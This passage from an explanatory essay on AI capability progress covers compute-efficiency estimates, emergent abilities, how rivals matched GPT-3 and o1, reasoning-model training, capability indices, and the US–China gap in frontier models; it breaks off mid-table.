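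A different approach gives faster rates of improvement. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, an approach the Epoch Capabilities Index also uses. They assumed that capability rises by a constant amount, k, for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, and that better methods add another amount, b. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, because each family used one training recipe at several sizes. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

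| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Loss in published results | 2.8 | |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss in experiments, extended to 2023 | 2.1 | |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Benchmark scores, k from Llama families | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | Benchmark scores, k from Llama families | 9 | 3 to 40 |
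| Ho and colleagues, k from all models | Benchmark scores | 2.7 to 3.5 | 1.1 to 6.5 |

These estimates don't necessarily conflict, because benchmark scores also reflect better data and training after the initial prediction stage, and the models are more recent. But most of the uncertainty comes from k. The Llama 3.1 family alone implies a yearly gain of 20, compared with 4 or 5 for the two older families. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test whether gains grow with scale, so their result doesn't show whether a few large ideas were responsible.

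### Why some abilities seemed to appear suddenly

Loss can fall smoothly while the score on a particular test leaps. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model must get all of them right, and its chance of success is the same at each step. Its overall success rate is that chance multiplied by itself ten times:

| Accuracy per step | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

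Going from 50 to 80 percent accuracy per step is the bigger improvement, but most of the rise in the test score comes afterwards. Measuring progress by a threshold hides the earlier gains, just as counting only non-stop transatlantic flights would hide earlier gains in aircraft range.

In June 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't, and collected dozens of examples. Scores on arithmetic problems, for instance, stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbed steeply. Extrapolating from the small models' scores would not have predicted the climb.

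Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. More than 92 percent of the apparent jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two measures that gave no credit for nearly correct answers. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the correct one, performance improved smoothly with model size.

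Later work complicated both positions. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues in China found that on some tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain point. This happened even when the scoring gave partial credit, so the choice of measure does not explain every sudden rise. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models had often received more training on the kinds of task used in tests. When they gave every model the same training on those tasks, the sudden rises gradually disappeared.

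A jump on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a jump in the underlying ability, and researchers should check it against the loss or a score that gives partial credit. The jump can still matter in practice. Someone who needs all ten steps done correctly will find a model that succeeds six times in ten much more useful than one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

### GPT-3 and the models that matched it

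OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. It had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, the company's 2019 model, but nearly the same design. If a user typed a few examples of a task, GPT-3 could often complete a new example correctly without further training.

The fullest account of how other groups matched GPT-3 is Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), which draws on case studies of nine models. Cottier estimated that GPT-3 came about 11 months early, with a 90 percent range of 5 to 17 months. This is a weighted average of three rough estimates: 25 months from the average trend in training compute, two months from a comparison with the largest models of the time, and a year from one researcher's comment. All three mainly concern when somebody would pay for such a large training run, rather than when the method would be ready,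 so any jump was mostly in spending.

DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3 was published, but did not publish it until 19 months after, in December 2021. Gopher is a doubtful example of copying, because DeepMind had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, who helped lead the work, told Cottier that GPT-3 added "an organizational push".

Meta's OPT-175B, published 23 months after GPT-3, was the first successful attempt to reproduce GPT-3 itself. Its accuracy was about 2 percent lower than GPT-3's on average across 14 benchmarks, and Rethink Priorities counted the two as equal. Meta released the trained parameters only to researchers who applied for them, so the model was not fully open-weight.

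Groups in several other countries built models of similar size:

| Model | Developer and country | Parameters (billions) | Announced | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPM | Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of AI, China | 2.6 | Late 2020 | Far smaller |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners, China | About 200 | April 2021 | Worse |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | 204 | May 2021 | Possibly equal |
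| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | 178 | August 2021 | Similar |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, China | 245 | October 2021 | Probably equal, in Chinese |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and a state-backed laboratory, China | 260 | December 2021 | Probably equal, in Chinese |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu, China | 130 | August 2022 | Probably better |

Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town* called CPM, the earliest of these, a step towards GPT-3, though far from its scale. Naver announced its model a year after GPT-3. The policy researcher Jack Clark called it "notable" for its size and as part of the spread of GPT-3-style models, according to VentureBeat's *Naver trained a GPT-3-like Korean language model*. Centre for the Governance of AI's *Trends in China's LLMs* describes how leading Chinese companies and universities began to compete more directly with Western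 laboratories by building such models.

Parameter count is a poor guide to whether these models had caught up with GPT-3. PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3 but trained on about 40 billion tokens instead of 300 billion, and used roughly a sixth of the compute. Estimates of HyperCLOVA's compute differ by a factor of ten, and Cottier gave it only a 50 percent chance of being at least as capable as GPT-3. The main reason to think Yuan 1.0 was as good as GPT-3 is that it used about an eighth more compute. But Yuan 1.0 worked in Chinese and GPT-3 mostly in English, so there was no direct test.

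China's lag between announcements was therefore about 17 months if Yuan 1.0 counts as GPT-3's equal. It was a little over two years if the standard is a better score on the same tests, because GLM-130B was the first of the Chinese models with clear evidence of beating GPT-3 on them. Its developers reported a lead of about one percentage point on a broad test of knowledge, four on a test of predicting a passage's last word and nine on a selection of BIG-Bench tasks. They chose which results to report, so these may make the model look better than it is. South Korea and Israel lagged by 12 to 15 months between announcements, if their models were as good as GPT-3.

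### What held copying back

The main obstacle to copying GPT-3 was the cost of compute. Rethink Priorities estimated that the final training run cost $12 million and that earlier experiments and failed runs raised the total to $49 million. The dataset was much cheaper, at about $660,000 before processing. The second-largest obstacle was a shortage of people who had experience training models across hundreds of chips. OpenAI had published the design and most of the training settings, so followers had few ideas to rediscover.

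Experience could partly substitute for money. According to Rethink Priorities, one of the three to seven best laboratories could have reproduced GPT-3 by 2022 with a compute budget of about $2 million. Four people with two years' experience between them would have needed about $10 million, because they would have wasted more compute on mistakes and paid more to rent chips.

EleutherAI, a group of independent researchers, tried to reproduce GPT-3 using chips that a cloud company provided for free. EleutherAI could not get enough chips, and in February 2022 it released a model with 20 billion parameters that performed worse than GPT-3. French research agencies gave computing time worth about $3 million to BigScience, an international collaboration organised by the company Hugging Face. In July 2022 BigScience released BLOOM, a model similar to GPT-3 that anyone could download.

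The cost of training a model of this size fell quickly. Meta's final training run for OPT-175B cost about $1.7 million, a seventh of what OpenAI is estimated to have spent on GPT-3 two years earlier, mainly because a newer Nvidia chip was up to six times as efficient. Free software for dividing a model among many chips also helped. Meta's team of 11 people took 78 days from the start of the project to the end of training, so much of the 23-month lag passed before the project began.

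Google and DeepMind already had the money, chips and engineers, but Cottier judged that they lacked the conviction that much larger language models would be worth the cost. Google finished PaLM, its first model clearly better than GPT-3, about 18 months after GPT-3 appeared. Cottier guessed that GPT-3's example had brought forward both laboratories' work by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. Public excitement may have contributed, and it grew most after people began posting GPT-3's output online, rather than when the paper came out.

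These conclusions come from one researcher's study of a small number of publicly known models, and many of the cost estimates could be several times too high or too low. The ranking of obstacles is more reliable, because compute cost far more than data or salaries. By September 2022 Cottier had found 13 models of GPT-3's general type and scale. As far as he could tell, well-funded AI companies had built or helped to build all of them.

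The Chinese models also conflict with Lee's recollection that large Chinese companies would not pay for serious work on transformers before ChatGPT. Inspur and Baidu had each trained a model on GPT-3's scale more than a year before ChatGPT's release. Lee may be right that most companies saw no profit in such work, and a state-backed laboratory helped Baidu with computing. But by 2021 at least some Chinese developers had the chips and engineers and were willing to spend millions of dollars.

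## Reasoning models, 2024 to 2025

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released a comparable reasoning model 130 days later. Chinese developers had taken between 17 months and a little over two years to match GPT-3.

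### Training a model to reason

Researchers had known since 2022 that language models solve more problems when prompted to write out their steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. OpenAI's advance was to train a model, o1, to write good steps. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, noted that o1 used chain of thought both in training and when answering.

OpenAI disclosed little about its training procedure, but DeepSeek later published its own. It starts with a model that can already predict text, and a set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions or coding tasks with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem. In the simplest version, an attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then gives each attempt a score, called its advantage:

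advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the words of that attempt more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from them, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

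This procedure needs no human examples of good reasoning. It makes the model more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that tend to come before right answers, including checking a result or dropping an approach that has failed.

Writing out more reasoning before answering helps partly because a model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, roughly two floating-point operations per active parameter. DeepSeek's model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so it does about 74 billion operations for a one-token answer. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning first, it does about 10,000 times as many operations, and each token can build on the ones before it.

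Working at length also lets a model correct its mistakes. In the earlier example of a ten-step problem, a model with 80 percent accuracy per step succeeded 11 percent of the time. Its success rate rises to 35 percent if it finds and fixes half its mistakes, and to 60 percent if it fixes three-quarters of them.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) placed o1 among the top 500 students in the United States on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the national mathematics olympiad. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74 percent of the 2024 exam, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o, the company's previous main model. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83 percent. However, o1 did only modestly well on ARC Prize's puzzles.

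### How many years early was o1-preview?

The research group Epoch AI rates models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines benchmarks by the method of Ho and colleagues. That method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Fitting this curve to many models and benchmarks at once allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch fixes it by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

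Judging by Epoch AI's capability scores, o1-preview came roughly a year and a half earlier than the previous pace of progress would predict. In the data behind *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which run to December 2025, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or 3.3 points a year. At that pace it would have reached 130.8 by September 2024. o1-preview scored 135.2, which is 4.5 points higher, or about 1.4 years of progress. Epoch AI's later estimates, from September 2026, are 126.2 for GPT-4 and 135.8 for o1-preview, which would make o1-preview 1.7 years early.

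The calculation again relies on a trend drawn through two points, and one of them is very uncertain. In the 2026 data, the 90 percent confidence interval for GPT-4's score runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If the true score is 130.1, there had been no progress since GPT-4 and the calculation is meaningless. If it is 120.8, the earlier trend was about 7 points a year and o1-preview came only seven months early.

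The 15 months after GPT-4 were also unusually slow. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022, so the index had risen by 7 points in the year before GPT-4. Using a longer or later period shrinks the jump a lot:

| Trend used, extended from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Points a year | Expected in September 2024 | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 130.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.0 | 131.2 | 0.8 |
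| Epoch's fitted rate before April 2024 | 8.3 | 131.9 | 0.4 |
| Epoch's fitted rate after April 2024 | 15.5 | 133.6 | 0.1 |

Another weakness is that equal steps on the index need not be equal steps in ability. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase as going from 115 to 130. The S-shaped curve determines the spacing, so a different curve could make the jump larger or smaller while ranking the models in the same order.

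METR, a research group that tests AI systems, uses a measure with clearer units. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Epoch's copy of METR's data gives 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, 18.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 22.2 for o1-preview. If growth had continued at the rate between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the time horizon would have been 23.4 minutes in September 2024, when o1-preview was released, so o1-preview was not ahead of that trend. The full version of o1, released that December, reached 39 minutes and was about three months ahead. These estimates are rough too, as the range for o1-preview is 12 to 41 minutes.

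Google's Gemini 2.0 models, which were of the older kind that answers without long reasoning, reached o1-preview's ECI score on 5 February 2025, less than five months after o1-preview's release. This gap is probably the best single estimate of how early o1-preview was, because it doesn't depend on extending a trend. It might understate the lead if methods developed for reasoning models had already improved models of the older kind.

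On any of these estimates the jump was small, far below the ten years that AI Impacts required. Training models to reason still counts as a breakthrough, because the older approach was starting to need very large amounts of compute. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model that did not reason at length before answering, came out in February 2025 and scored 137.6. o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly ten times its speculative figure for o1. Reasoning models use much more compute to answer each question, so comparing only training compute somewhat overstates their advantage.

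### A jump or a faster pace?

Epoch also found that progress sped up. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the index rises by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and 15.5 points a year after. Epoch calls this a 90 percent acceleration, though the two rates imply slightly less. Its 90 percent interval for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one is 1.3 to 3.1.

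The bend falls five months before the release of o1-preview, and even the latest date in Epoch's interval for it, 19 August 2024, is before that release. Something else may have sped up progress first, or the early date may come from the method. The fit cannot show a jump because its two lines have to meet. If scores did jump in September, the second line would have to start climbing earlier to reach the higher level, which would move the bend back into the spring.

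A bend in such a short series can also appear by chance. When Ho and colleagues tested a similar method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. Epoch's fit is better supported than that error rate suggests, because two lines fit better than one in 80 to 90 percent of resampled datasets. But Epoch did not compare the two-line fit with a gradually accelerating curve.

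Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, which allowed for both a jump and a change of pace. On three of four measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, the separate lines predicted later results best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. In the latest ECI data, reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and other models by 6.

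The faster pace soon mattered more than the jump. In September 2024 the best reasoning model was about 4 points ahead of the best non-reasoning model, or eight months of progress at the older models' rate of 6 points a year. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, while extending the older models' trend gives about 143, a gap of more than three years' progress at the older rate. The extended trend is hypothetical, because the leading laboratories had moved their effort to reasoning models, but the gap is large enough to leave little doubt that the pace changed.

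A faster pace also means that the same gap in ability amounts to a shorter lag. A country 7 points behind is 14 months behind if the index rises by 6 points a year, but 6 months behind if it rises by 14. The lag in months can therefore shrink even if the follower's models get no closer to the leader's in ability.

The reason for the faster pace is less clear. Within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, using more compute for each answer and having models write out their reasoning at length, and Epoch could not separate the effects of these changes. The three measures that accelerated also consist largely of maths and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine-learning tasks, with no outside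 tools. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real change, but the result is a reason to doubt that progress sped up equally on all tasks.

### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

Fast progress after a new method may not last. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, proposed that what looks like steady exponential growth in METR's time horizons is really two technologies taking off one after the other. Their model multiplies the ability of the base model, before any training to reason, by the benefit of reasoning:

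time horizon = c × base × (1 + g × reasoning)

Here c and g are constants, and the reasoning term is zero for models that don't use it. Both base and reasoning follow S-shaped curves over time, growing almost exponentially at first and then levelling off. If the base model alone levels off at a time horizon of 10 minutes, and reasoning eventually multiplies this by 20, the horizon stops growing at 200 minutes unless developers find a new way to multiply it.

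Ge and colleagues proved more generally that if ability is the product of several such curves, their growth rates add up. With three technologies in their early phase, ability grows three times as fast as with one. The rate falls each time a technology levels off, and growth stops when the last one does. Steady exponential growth therefore requires new breakthroughs to arrive about as fast as old ones level off.

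They fitted the model to 15 leading systems, the newest from November 2025. The base curve reaches its midpoint, where growth starts to slow, in November 2024, and the reasoning curve reaches its midpoint in June 2026. They also fitted a simpler model with a single S-shaped curve, which reaches its midpoint in June 2025.

The single curve has predicted poorly. An S-shaped curve is at half its final height at the midpoint, and the best models of mid-2025 had time horizons of around 100 minutes, which implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025 and not among the 15 systems, had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes. The interval runs from under two hours to about 20 hours, so this estimate is weak evidence on its own. But the ECI, which closely tracks the logarithm of the time horizon, shows no slowdown either. The best score rose about 15 points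 a year from September 2024 to August 2025, and at the same rate from then until June 2026.

The two-part model is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until early July 2026. Earlier results don't distinguish the two forecasts, and later results cover only about three months.

The evidence for the model was thin from the start. The version in which base and reasoning each follow an S-shaped curve fits the data much better than the version in which each grows exponentially, with a mean squared error of 204 against 2,875. But these errors are in minutes, so the few newest AI models, with horizons of an hour or more, count for far more than all the earlier ones. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that they had judged the model on the same data they fitted it to and that it had more adjustable parameters than METR's. They offered it as a plausible alternative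 rather than a refutation.

The assumption that each technology levels off is also doubtful. The transformer's advantage over older networks kept growing as developers added compute, so one breakthrough can keep adding to progress for years. Reasoning could do the same if more reinforcement learning and letting systems work longer continue to help. The model is most useful as a warning about extrapolation. METR extended a record that already included the arrival of reasoning models, and extending it assumes that further advances of that size will come or that the existing ones will keep producing gains for a long time.

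### How DeepSeek matched o1

Rivals learned from OpenAI's announcement of o1 that large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked. OpenAI also published charts of o1's accuracy rising with more training and with more time to think. It did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the model's size, and it showed users only a summary of the model's chain of thought. Outsiders proposed several explanations of how o1 worked, some involving a search through possible steps, as in AlphaGo.

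DeepSeek already had an important part of the method. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, it had published GRPO, the group-based form of reinforcement learning described above, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. On 20 November, 69 days after o1-preview, it released R1-Lite-Preview, a trial version of its reasoning model, in its chatbot. DeepSeek reported that the model scored higher than o1-preview on maths tests but lower on science questions. Alibaba released an open-weight trial model, QwQ-32B-Preview, about a week later.

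DeepSeek released the full model, DeepSeek-R1, on 20 January 2025, along with a paper describing how it had trained the model. The parameters were free to download. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 solved 79.8 percent of AIME problems, compared with 79.2 percent for the December version of o1. R1 also scored slightly higher on MATH, a set of competition problems, but lower on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, with 71.5 percent to o1's 75.7.

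Whether R1 had caught up depends on which OpenAI model it needed to match. R1 was well ahead of o1-preview on the ECI but about 3 points behind o1:

| Model | Developer and country | Released | Days after o1-preview | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI, United States | 12 September 2024 | | 135.8 |
| o1 | OpenAI, United States | 17 December 2024 | 96 | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 139.7 |
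| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic, United States | 24 February 2025 | 165 | 141.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google, United States | 31 March 2025 | 200 | 144.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Alibaba, China | 25 July 2025 | 316 | 144.8 |

The dates come from Epoch's data, which uses the version of o1 that OpenAI offered to software developers. METR's time horizons give the same order, with 22 minutes for o1-preview, 27 for R1 and 39 for o1. China therefore took a little over four months to match o1-preview and about seven to pass o1. Epoch's average for the Chinese lag since 2023 is also seven months. Google has far more compute than DeepSeek and still needed three and a half months to pass o1, so the work itself, rather than being in another country, caused much of the delay.

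These lags understate OpenAI's lead, because it had o1 working before it announced anything. The September announcement already included o1's test scores, although customers could use only the preview. But a rival can also finish a copy long before releasing it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, yet Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until more than five months after that announcement.

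DeepSeek's most important finding was that the method needed only a single model that wrote out its working and learned from its final answers. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it any worked solutions. R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent during training. Its working was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples. DeepSeek also tried the kind of tree search that AlphaGo used but could not get it to improve the model steadily.

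DeepSeek built R1 on V3, an ordinary language model it had released less than a month earlier, so comparing the two also gives an unusually clean measurement of what reasoning adds. V3 scored 133.1 on the ECI and R1 scored 139.7, a gain of 6.6 points. Epoch estimates that the additional training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 18 percent of the compute used for V3.

Getting the same gain from more compute alone would have taken about 5 times as much. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, 6.6 ECI points are about 0.28. They estimate k, the effect of compute on capability, at 0.168, so the compute-equivalent gain is exp(0.28 / 0.168), or about 5. It could be from 4 to 10, depending on which family of Llama models is used to estimate k. The true gain may be larger, since DeepSeek had already used an early reasoning model to help train V3.

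Epoch estimates that R1's training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, and o1's perhaps 4 × 10^25. The tenfold difference is much less certain than these figures suggest, because OpenAI has not disclosed o1's compute, and Epoch assumes that the company built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute to teach it to reason. R1 was also weaker than o1 overall, and neither figure includes experiments, on which AI companies spend more compute than on their final training runs. DeepSeek may also have benefited from the outputs of OpenAI's models, as OpenAI has alleged. Still, R1 shows that a company with a strong base model could add reasoning with far fewer resources than OpenAI had.

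### Passing the ability to smaller models

DeepSeek also used R1 to train smaller models. It collected about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's answers with the working included, and trained existing open-weight models to imitate them. At around 5,000 tokens each, the examples came to some 4 billion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek had used for V3's initial training. Epoch lists the published scores of four models that DeepSeek built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family:

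| Model | Active parameters (billions) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter model is much smaller relative to R1 than the table suggests. R1 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, but a computer running it has to store all 671 billion, about 20 times as many as the smaller model has. The smaller model's AIME score was still 91 percent of R1's.

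How much of R1's ability the distilled models kept depended heavily on the test, and MATH alone would make distillation look far more effective than it was. Even the smallest model kept 86 percent of R1's score on MATH, but only 36 percent on the harder AIME. It did worse still on GPQA, where its score of 33.8 percent was only about 9 points above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. R1 scored about 46 points above chance.

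Imitating R1 also worked much better for a small model than repeating R1's own training. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 47 percent of AIME problems after DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to it, compared with 72.6 percent for the model of the same size distilled from R1. A follower with access to a strong model's reasoning could therefore get better results with less compute than one that had to discover good reasoning by trial and error. OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning, but anyone could generate as much of R1's as they could afford.

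## The frontier models of 2026 and the gap between countries

Several test scores rose steeply in 2026. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March, is a set of small games without instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying moves. People can solve all of the games. The best AI model in March scored 0.5 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September.

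Coverage of Astra's launch often gave a higher figure, such as the 99.9 percent in 李 (2026), *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*. ARC Prize measured that score with software that relied on OpenAI's own features for handling long sessions. It measured 62.7 percent with the standard software it uses for every developer's models, so that is the figure to compare with March's.

Models' hacking ability also rose sharply. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, tests models on hacking tasks from beginner to expert level. In April it reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations. Both did better than the earlier trend implied. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts their gains among the largest the institute has observed since it began testing.

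The two models came out 16 days apart. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, and the institute took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models. Similar training at both companies, on top of a general rise in ability, is a more likely cause than a secret discovery, which the two companies are unlikely to have both made at nearly the same time.

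The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests, shows no comparable break. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. After the acceleration of 2024, the best score had been rising by about 15.5 points a year. At that pace, it would have reached 166.6 on the day Astra came out, so Astra was less than two weeks ahead of the trend. Against a slower trend of 14 points a year, Astra was just under two months ahead.

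Mythos Preview has no official ECI score, but Anthropic published a score for it on its own version of the index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) converts this to about 161, with a range of 158 to 166. Growth of 15.5 points a year from GPT-5 would give about 160 on 7 April, when Anthropic announced the model. Mythos Preview was therefore roughly on trend, although a score at the top of the range would put it four months ahead.

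A model far above the trend should also hold the record for a long time. GPT-4 held the ECI record for about a year. Epoch AI found, in data through June 2026, that no model since has led for even a third as long.

### How steady progress produces a leap in one score

The index and the single tests can both be right, because on the ECI's S-shaped curves a steady rise in ability produces an uneven rise in the score. Suppose ability rises by a steady 15 points a year and a fairly steep test takes a model from 50 to 92 percent over 5 of those points:

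| Month | Ability minus the test's difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0.7% |
| 4 | −5 | 8% |
| 8 | 0 | 50% |
| 12 | +5 | 92% |
| 16 | +10 | 99% |

From the scores alone, something dramatic would seem to have happened between months 4 and 12. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster, so either its curve is steeper than this one or models improved faster at its kind of problem than at most others.

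Part of the steepness comes from the scoring. ARC Prize divides the number of moves a person needs by the number a program needs, and squares the result. A program that takes ten times as many moves as a person scores 1 percent on a level, one that takes twice as many scores 25 percent, and one that takes 25 percent more scores 64 percent. An eightfold improvement in efficiency can therefore raise the score 64-fold.

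Test designers also choose problems that current models fail, because a test that models already half solve would attract little interest. Scores on new tests therefore tend to start on the flat part of the curve, just before the steep part. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, followed this pattern. The best score was about 5 percent at its launch in July 2025, and 李 reports 97.6 percent for Astra on a corrected version of the set. ARC-AGI-3 did not exist before 2026, so there is no past trend for judging how many years early any score on it came.

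This explanation works less well for hacking, because UK AISI had tracked hacking ability since 2023 and the April models exceeded an established trend. But a real jump in one field can barely show in an average. If one test in ten gains a year of extra progress and the rest gain none, an equally weighted index gains only about five weeks.

The ECI is also becoming less precise for the best models, because few tests are still hard enough to separate them. In data from spring 2026, Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 159.4, with a 90 percent interval from 155.8 to 167.5. The upper end is 8 points above the estimate, or about six months of progress. This uncertainty could hide a 2026 jump in general ability equal to a few months of progress, but not one equal to several years. The evidence of a jump in hacking ability is stronger, though it comes mainly from one institute's tests.

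### Seven months, on average

By Epoch AI's count, every model that has held the ECI record since 2023 came from the United States. That result depends a little on how the count treats Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Epoch's table credits Gemini 3 Pro, the record holder of November 2025, to both the United States and Britain.

Epoch measured how far China was behind by taking the best Chinese model available on each day and finding the most recent date when the best American model was no better, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. The gap for that day is the time between the two dates. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the daily gaps averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14.

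The 14-month lag is for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The first Chinese model to pass it on the index came out in May 2024. The lag was shorter than for GPT-3, but the figure is uncertain because GPT-4's score is uncertain. It also compares when models were released rather than when laboratories built them. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it.

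Averaging over days matters because the gap grows by one day every day until China releases a better model. Measuring only on the days of Chinese releases shows the gap only at its smallest. In July 2025, for example, Alibaba released a model that scored 145.3, about two points below the American record. By December, no Chinese model had clearly beaten Alibaba's, while the American record had risen to 154.0. OpenAI's o3, by then eight months old, was still ahead of every Chinese model.

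Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, while the best American ones are closed. Comparing open models with closed ones is therefore nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones. Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models at four months and 8 points for January to May 2026, compared with an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a range of four to eight months, using other organisations' data.

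Epoch's four-month estimate depends on a generous rule for catching up. Its researchers randomly resampled the test scores many times and recalculated the index each time. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. When they instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. That fits the 8-point gap better, since 8 points is about six months of progress at the recent pace.

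### DeepSeek V4 and the choice of tests

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the company behind R1. CAISI (2026) found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. In DeepSeek's own published test results, V4 looked level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

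Both results can be accurate, because the gap varied enormously from test to test. These are six of CAISI's nine:

| Test | Field | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
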